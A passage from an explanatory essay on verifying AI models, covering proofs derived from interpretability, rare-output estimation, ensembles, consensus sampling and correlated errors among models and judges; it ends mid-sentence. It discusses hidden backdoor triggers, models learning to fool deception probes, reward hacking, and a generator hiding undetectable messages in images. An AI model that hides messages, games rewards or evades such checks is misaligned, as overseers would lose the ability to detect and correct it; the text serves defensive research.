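Some researchers think that training against such a check could be safe if it starts early enough. The check would only have to work until the model could deceive it, and by then training might have given the model a simple, easily verified property that rules out deception. Nobody has yet shown that such a property exists for a capable model.

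Christiano advised developers to train against transparency tools only if they had a great deal of faith in them. If they had any doubts, he advised treating a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously reworking the project. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions a similar practice of not training on the model's written chain of thought. Keeping a tool out of training preserves much, but not all, of its value as a test. If developers start again every time the tool raises an alarm, they will eventually release a model that passes, and each new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass.

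## Explanations used as proofs

An auditor who misunderstands a model may never find out. One way to catch such mistakes is to turn an explanation of the model into a mathematical proof about its behaviour. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the proof will guarantee very little. A good explanation also shortens the proof, because someone who knows how a model works can deal with many inputs at once instead of checking them one by one.

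### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average the models get 99.92% of inputs right.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, and with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸.

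The model's parameters implement a simple mechanism. Attention gives every number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. A number therefore gets about 480 times as much weight as one that is five smaller. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

Even knowing only how attention combines numbers makes the proof much shorter. Take the list 50, 3, 7, 20 and some wrong answer the model might give. Let g(t) be what each number t in the list adds to the lead of 50 over that wrong answer, before attention divides by the total weight. The last number has a special role in these models, so keep it fixed at 20, and ignore the order of the others. The answer 50 is ahead if g(50) + g(3) + g(7) + g(20) is positive, and this sum equals

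½[g(50) + g(3) + g(3) + g(20)] + ½[g(50) + g(7) + g(7) + g(20)]

If the model gives the correct answer for the lists 50, 3, 3, 20 and 50, 7, 7, 20, both brackets are positive, so it must also give the correct answer for 50, 3, 7, 20. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. It assumes the numbers are in the worst possible order.

More of the mechanism gives a still shorter proof. Numbers far below the largest get so little weight that the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the model copies whichever does the most harm. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

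| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, with cruder sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how the proof adds up worst cases. Suppose it needs the lowest possible value of 10y + (z − 10y), where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the first term is lowest when y is 0 and the second when y is 1. Moving the −10y into the first term removes this contradiction. The researchers could tell where such a rearrangement would help because they knew which parts of the model barely vary.

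A mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee here, because each proof includes a general argument that its calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. A poor explanation only weakens the guarantee. Informal explanations lack this protection. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up studies, describes compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism.

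The 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, but it covers only average accuracy. The model could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 lists, whereas a typical model is wrong on about 13,000. A rare trigger could easily be among those 790,000.

### Small errors that add up

No explanation matches a trained model's weights exactly. In these models, the rule that larger numbers get more attention is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the same part of the weights. The rest looks like noise, and removing it would hardly change the model's answers. But a proof still has to account for the noise, by assuming that it always does as much damage as possible.

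Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects of up to 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 1, ten times as much. If this tenfold gap multiplies across four layers, the worst case is 10,000 times the typical error.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The attention rule comes from multiplying several matrices, each close to a very simple one. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability wouldn't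 solve the problem, and the problem would get worse in models with dozens of layers.

### Circuits with certificates

Verification can also support a more modest claim, that only certain parts of a network matter. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit, and usually test it on a sample of inputs while holding the rest of the network at zero or typical values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They put a copy of the circuit C beside the full network G, give both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to show that

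for every x within ε of a chosen image: ‖C(x) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ

They can also prove that the circuit still matches the network when the other parts take any values that a range of inputs could produce. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found by sampling stop matching the network.

Small circuits are easier to understand, but it is hard to know when a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose three components add a, b and −b to the output. The last two cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. Testing components one at a time would miss this, because removing any single one changes the output.

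For a network with 1,000 components, about ten checks are enough to find a circuit with at least one part that can't be removed. Finding a circuit where no part can be removed on its own may take on the order of a million checks, and the result could still contain a useless pair of parts that cancel out, such as b and −b. A search for the smallest circuit might have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

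Checking each circuit can also be hard. A circuit with no components gives a constant output, and proving that it matches the network means proving that the network's output always stays close to that constant. This is an ordinary verification problem, so checking a circuit is at least as hard as verification in the worst case.

The certificate for a circuit shows only that the parts of the network outside it hardly matter for inputs near the chosen images. To explain the circuit, people still have to work out what it does.

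### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested dealing with noise by considering its typical effect instead of its worst possible effect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), led by Christiano, takes this approach and has described its work as an attempt to combine interpretability and formal verification. ARC studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a model's behaviour from its structure but can be wrong.

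Suppose a model fails only if two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 1,000. These numbers are enough to prove only that the model fails on at most one input in 1,000. A heuristic argument would start from the presumption that the conditions are independent, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then finds that the same feature causes both conditions, the estimate rises to as much as one in 1,000. New information can overturn a heuristic argument in this way, but not a correct proof.

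*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that such estimates can be terrible. ARC hopes that whenever one fails, some structure in the model explains the failure, and that including it would correct the estimate. This is a conjecture, and ARC has no general method for finding the structure.

ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it admits it can't define precisely. The main rule is never to assume that a model's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. That assumption would fail for a model whose behaviour changes only on a rare trigger. For the hash trigger, treating the hash as random avoids the assumption and gives the trigger's probability without anyone having to find an input that sets it off.

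### The probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such estimates on three language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

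Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) normally and q(x) under the new distribution, each sampled input that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) of a hit. Such an input therefore counts as a ten-thousandth of a hit if the new distribution makes it 10,000 times as likely. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other also allows for combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

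The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones.

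Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely more accurate than guessing the same probability for every token. But importance sampling only works if it finds inputs that produce the rare output, which makes it a form of red-teaming. Training a model to lower the resulting estimate would be much like adversarial training. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in extrapolation, which could in principle reduce the probability of a failure that no search can find.

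Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking. The earlier study had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

The paper's own method breaks a rare event into stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability is one in a million. At each stage, the method uses a distribution fitted to real activations to generate new ones that pass the latest threshold. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition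 on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because the errors it makes tend to be overestimates. An audit for catastrophic failures would probably want to penalize underestimates more, since an estimate that is far too low could make a dangerous model appear safe.

Both studies deal with single tokens and random text. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long outputs or actions in the world, and that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token.

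### Estimates without running the model

All these methods run the model on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no samples. The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections shows the idea. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ + x₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of its ReLU as 1/√π, or about 0.564. The same is true of x₁ − x₂, so the network's average output is about 1.128.

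In deeper networks, the values in later layers are not exactly normally distributed. The method therefore also tracks cumulants, which describe the mean and spread of the values, how they vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution. Like bound propagation, it works through the layers one by one, but it passes on an approximate distribution instead of bounds.

ARC tested the method on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events. The method does less well on deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed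 version did worse than sampling.

Trained networks are a much bigger obstacle, because training creates specific patterns that these corrections miss. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. For the inductive step, ARC hopes to follow a network through training and update a set of hints about which patterns matter. Following the training might also help when cryptographic methods hide a network's workings, which could make it impossible to analyse from the finished weights alone. ARC has not yet fully solved any nontrivial example. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve the estimates for random networks, calls extending them to trained networks "remarkably hard".

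If ARC succeeds, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe ever occurred in training. As with a deception probe, however, the model could learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer. Someone would also have to specify formally what counts as a catastrophe. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that an explanation has limited room, and a hidden plan to misbehave may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training. It is unclear what would make the explanation include such a plan but leave out the countless other details that don't affect performance.

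### Why the size of the models matters

Gross and colleagues combined verification and interpretability, but only on one-layer models with a task anyone can specify in a sentence. Their 95.3% proof checks combinations of three numbers. Replacing the 64 numbers with a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give about 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion pairs. Larger models would therefore need the shorter proofs, which gave much weaker guarantees even for the one-layer models.

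The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny networks, many of them trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two, ARC calculated from the weights that it should fail on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It does not yet fully understand one with 432, even though the models in Gross and colleagues' study are almost 20 times as large.

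The 432-parameter network gets 95.3% of lists of ten numbers right. ARC identified what several of its units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and the researchers used the same idea to build a better network by hand, which was 99% accurate. But most of the other units have many connections and no obvious role, and the errors in the descriptions grow as the units get more complex. The researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

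In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still presented these networks as an open challenge. According to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano has since made finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment his main focus for six months.

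## What agreement among several models guarantees

Ensembling avoids the need to explain a model's weights by relying on models that fail on different inputs. The protection this gives depends on how the system combines the models' outputs and how often their errors coincide.

### Averaging, voting and unanimity

Suppose three image classifiers process a photograph of a mushroom and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 that it is safe to eat. Averaging these gives 0.6. A majority vote counts only the answer each classifier rates more likely, so "safe" wins by two votes to one. A system that acts only when all three agree would abstain, and the user could ask an expert.

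If the classifiers err independently, each on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each err independently on 10% of questions, majority voting cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and requiring unanimity cuts it to 0.1³ = 0.1%. But all three are right only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so a system that requires unanimity abstains on 27% of questions.

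The Condorcet jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes how likely a majority vote is to be right when an odd number of voters choose between two answers and each voter is right with the same probability p. Maloyan (2026) notes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the theorem requires the voters to err independently and p to be above 0.5. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1. If p is 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

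For worst-case reliability, these conditions have to hold on every input. A model that is right on 90% of questions overall may still be wrong 80% of the time on one particular question, and taking a majority of three independent answers to it raises the error rate to about 90%. Independence matters just as much. If all the models fail on the same 1% of inputs, adding more votes can't bring the error rate below 1%, and real models share many of their errors.

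### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on the Towers of Hanoi, a long puzzle with simple steps. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

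Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle perfectly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their system makes a separate call to the model for each move, and the prompt contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system keeps sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

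1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per move, which gives only a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

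The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the overall error rate much, but they often occurred on the same moves. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

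Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each move had one right answer, so a program could check whether answers matched exactly, and all the necessary information fitted in a short prompt. Most importantly, the errors were rare and mostly random. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that tasks requiring new ideas may not split into such easy steps.

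Voting can fail on a much shorter puzzle if the model consistently gets one step wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar voting system on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places. The prompt again contained the strategy. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the 288-move puzzle with 16 pieces on each side in 96% of attempts, but it never solved the 255-move puzzle with 15. The model got some of those 255 moves wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win.

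Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate on the 15-piece puzzle to 100% by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. They also found that different models struggled with mostly different moves, which suggests that a mixture of models might do better than repeated votes from one.

### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can also show when its answer is uncertain. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, in which a developer trains the same type of network several times with different random starting weights and averages the resulting probabilities. The training data force the networks to agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement should indicate distribution shift.

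Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. The uncertainty of an ensemble then has exactly two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

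Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, their average is an even split. The total uncertainty is then 0.5, of which 0.18 is the networks' average individual uncertainty and 0.32 is disagreement. If both networks give an even split, the total is still 0.5 but the disagreement is zero.

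The researchers trained 13 ensembles of five image classifiers and tested them on ordinary and shifted photographs. The members of each ensemble disagreed more on the shifted photographs, but each member was also less certain individually. When the members were equally uncertain about an ordinary and a shifted photograph, they disagreed by almost the same amount on both. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond a single network's uncertainty.

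A larger network could also match an ensemble's accuracy. In one comparison, a single wide network almost matched the score of four smaller ones combined, and improved on much the same images. When the photographs changed, ensembles lost about as much accuracy as single networks that started out equally accurate. Abe and colleagues still found that ensembles beat their individual members, so ensembling remains a convenient way to improve a system.

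These results concern average performance on natural photographs and on photographs altered with blur, fog and similar effects. They don't show that a larger network could replace an ensemble as protection against a hidden trigger, which separately trained networks would probably not share.

Deep ensembles remain a standard method. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) lists them alongside Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random. Both methods multiply the computation needed for each answer, and deep ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training. Newer methods save computation by letting the members share most of their weights.

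With language models, developers often sample several answers from one model instead of comparing several models. *DiscoUQ* (2026) describes two common techniques. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Semantic uncertainty groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" count as the same answer, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. *DiscoUQ*'s own method also analyses what the answers disagree about. All three methods can detect an answer that changes from sample to sample, but not a false answer that the model gives every time.

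### Acting only when every model agrees

Christiano's 2017 list of approaches to reliability included consensus, which he later dropped. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Developers train several models that all do well on the training data.
2. On every input, at least one of these models behaves acceptably.
3. The system acts only when all the models choose the same action.
4. Every action the system takes is therefore acceptable.

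This is a much stronger guarantee than voting can give. One good model is enough, even if all the others are hostile, and nobody has to know which one it is. But abstaining must be safe, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop the way a chatbot can decline to answer. A single hostile model could also leave the system unable to act by disagreeing at a critical moment.

The weak point is step 2. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that makes this step true by construction. The system translates questions into database queries, and each candidate model assigns every word a set of database symbols. The system considers every candidate that fits the training examples and answers only if they all agree. If the true translation rule is among the candidates, every answer is correct, even if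 an adversary chooses the questions.

Suppose the training examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its correct query. These examples show what "Iowa" and "Ohio" mean, but not whether the symbol for a city comes from "cities" or from "in", or whether the symbol for area comes from "area" or from "of", so four candidates remain. All four translate "area of Ohio" correctly, so the system answers it. They disagree about "cities of Ohio" because some leave out the city symbol or add the area symbol. The system therefore replies that it doesn't know.

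The researchers showed that the system can compare just two suitably random candidates from a slightly larger set instead of checking every candidate. If any candidates disagree about an input, those two will almost certainly disagree as well. On GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography, every answer was right even though the questions didn't fully fit the assumptions. The tradeoff was that the system produced the complete query for only 59% of the questions.

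The method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because they are too flexible. For almost any new input and any answer, some network fits all the training data and gives that answer, so a system that consulted every such network would almost always abstain. In practice, developers can train only a handful of networks and hope that at least one generalises correctly. Training more networks makes that more likely but also makes agreement rarer. Ten independent models that each err 10% of the time would all be wrong on one question in ten billion, but they would all be right on only 35%.

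A few networks trained separately may still make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by how much people would like them. Language models can learn to get high scores with bad answers, a problem called reward hacking. Ensembles reduced it, especially when the reward models had differed since the first stage of training. But they didn't eliminate it, because some bad answers got high scores from every reward model in the ensemble.

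In another version of consensus, the AI asks for help instead of abstaining. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), an AI learns to imitate a person by keeping a list of candidate models of that person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. Suppose three leading candidates give "brake" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and "steer" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The AI then brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.2.

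The paper proves a limit on how likely a disaster can be with the AI in control, provided that the disaster would be unlikely with the person in control. It also proves that requests for help quickly become rarer. But the guarantee requires one of the leading candidates to describe the person accurately, so it still depends on step 2.

### Consensus sampling

Exact agreement is a poor test for models that write long answers, because two good essays will almost never be identical. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, which they revised in 2026, compare probabilities instead. Their algorithm takes k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe, and works as follows:

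1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y isn't returned, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

An output that only one model is likely to produce will rarely get through. Suppose k is 3, s is 2 and R is 5, and that there are only three possible outputs:

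| | Safe output 1 | Safe output 2 | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of acceptance if drawn | 75% | 67% | 0% |

The chance that a round produces an answer, which Kalai and colleagues call Z, is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. The algorithm abstains if all five rounds fail, which has a probability of

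(1 − Z)ᴿ = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

It never returns the unsafe output, whereas using the answer of one of the three models chosen at random would do so 30% of the time.

The general guarantee has a short proof. In any one round, the algorithm draws y with a probability equal to the average of all k numbers, then accepts it with the probability in step 3. Multiplying the two shows that it returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest numbers. That average can't exceed the average over any particular group of s models, including the s models that are safest overall. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in each round is at most the average risk of those s models. With R rounds,

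risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

For example, if the two safest of three models each give one unsafe answer in a million, the risk over five rounds is at most five in a million, whatever the third model does.

The proof holds for any definition of an unsafe output, so developers don't need the formal specification that makes verification so difficult. The guarantee also covers hidden triggers like the hash example. With k = 3 and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two models. The guarantee helps less against jailbreaks, because the same wording often works on many models.

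Consensus sampling can block outputs whose danger nobody could detect by inspecting them. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so that it is provably undetectable without a key. Kalai and colleagues gave 30 prompts to three copies of an image generator, one of which hid an invented credit card number in each picture. Choosing among the three at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

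This was an easy test, as the researchers acknowledge. The two safe sources were the same model, so they always gave an image the same probability. The test also used only 30 prompts, so zero failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

The guarantee is useful only if the models assumed to be safe really are. If every model is unsafe, the algorithm will be too. It can do worse than a random choice if developers overestimate how many models are safe. Suppose a second copy of model C replaces model B in the example, while s stays at 2. The averages of the two smallest numbers become 0.1, 0 and 0.45, and the algorithm returns the unsafe output about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a random choice. Setting s to 1 would bring the risk back to zero, but the algorithm would abstain 59% of the time.

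Long answers cause a different problem, because even safe models may give very different probabilities to the same text. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and adding these up. Suppose one model writes "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time, and another does the reverse. Their overlap on one such choice is 40% + 40% = 80%. After 100 independent choices it is about 4%, and after 500 it is below one in 100,000, although the models differ only in style. With so little overlap, the algorithm would almost always abstain.

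Models overlap more easily on short answers with a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap more, but they leave most of that work to future research. The guarantee applies to one answer at a time, so the risk and any leaked information can build up over many answers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the outputs it had rejected, choosing among those that came closest to acceptance. The paper reports better robustness and usefulness than the original algorithm, but the limit on the risk gains a second term:

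risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here ρ is the probability that the output is unsafe when the algorithm has to return one it had rejected. In the worked example, the probability that all five rounds draw the unsafe output is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. In that case the original algorithm would abstain, but the successor has to return the unsafe output.

The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. Making it negligible takes very many rounds when Z is tiny, and a larger R also raises the first term. With long answers and little overlap, nearly every answer could come from the fallback, and the limit would then guarantee almost nothing. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai points out that there are worse failures than abstaining.

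## Why models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they tend to fail on different inputs. Suppose two models judge false claims. Model 1 accepts a false claim with probability p₁ and model 2 with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when both accept the same false claim. Its probability is

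p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula rearranges the definition of ρ, which is the extra overlap divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
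|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims.

Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If two models each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a trillion. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail on about one in ten million. Adding the second model then reduces the failure rate by a factor of about ten instead of a million.

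### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used two such programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

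Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

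The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the point being examined can be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

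Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process too casual. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures were independent. A NASA follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested this on 20 programs from four universities, and it too rejected independence.

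Knight and Leveson had the better argument on this narrow question. Their critics had no measurements to show that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, though they may have been right that it would. Voting still helped in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

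The overlap in failures is hardest to measure directly in systems that must be extremely reliable, where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at this level of reliability. Critical aircraft systems are usually limited to one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that two programs fail together less often than this would take about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

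Cost also used to limit N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. The question now is whether language models fail more independently than those students did.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually have ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%.

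Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This is a problem for ensembles, because developers would want to combine the best models available.

The 60% is a share of joint errors, not of all questions. Gorbett and colleagues report that the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all HELM questions. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the remaining mistakes become more alike.

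Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time by chance, mostly because both are right. If they actually agree 88% of the time, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model gives each option, so a confident answer counts differently from a near-tie. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

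A model is a poor judge of similar models because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. When Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to mark answers without an answer key, it accepted 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

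### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often use panels of models from different companies as judges, hoping that the models' errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

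If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their effective number of votes is

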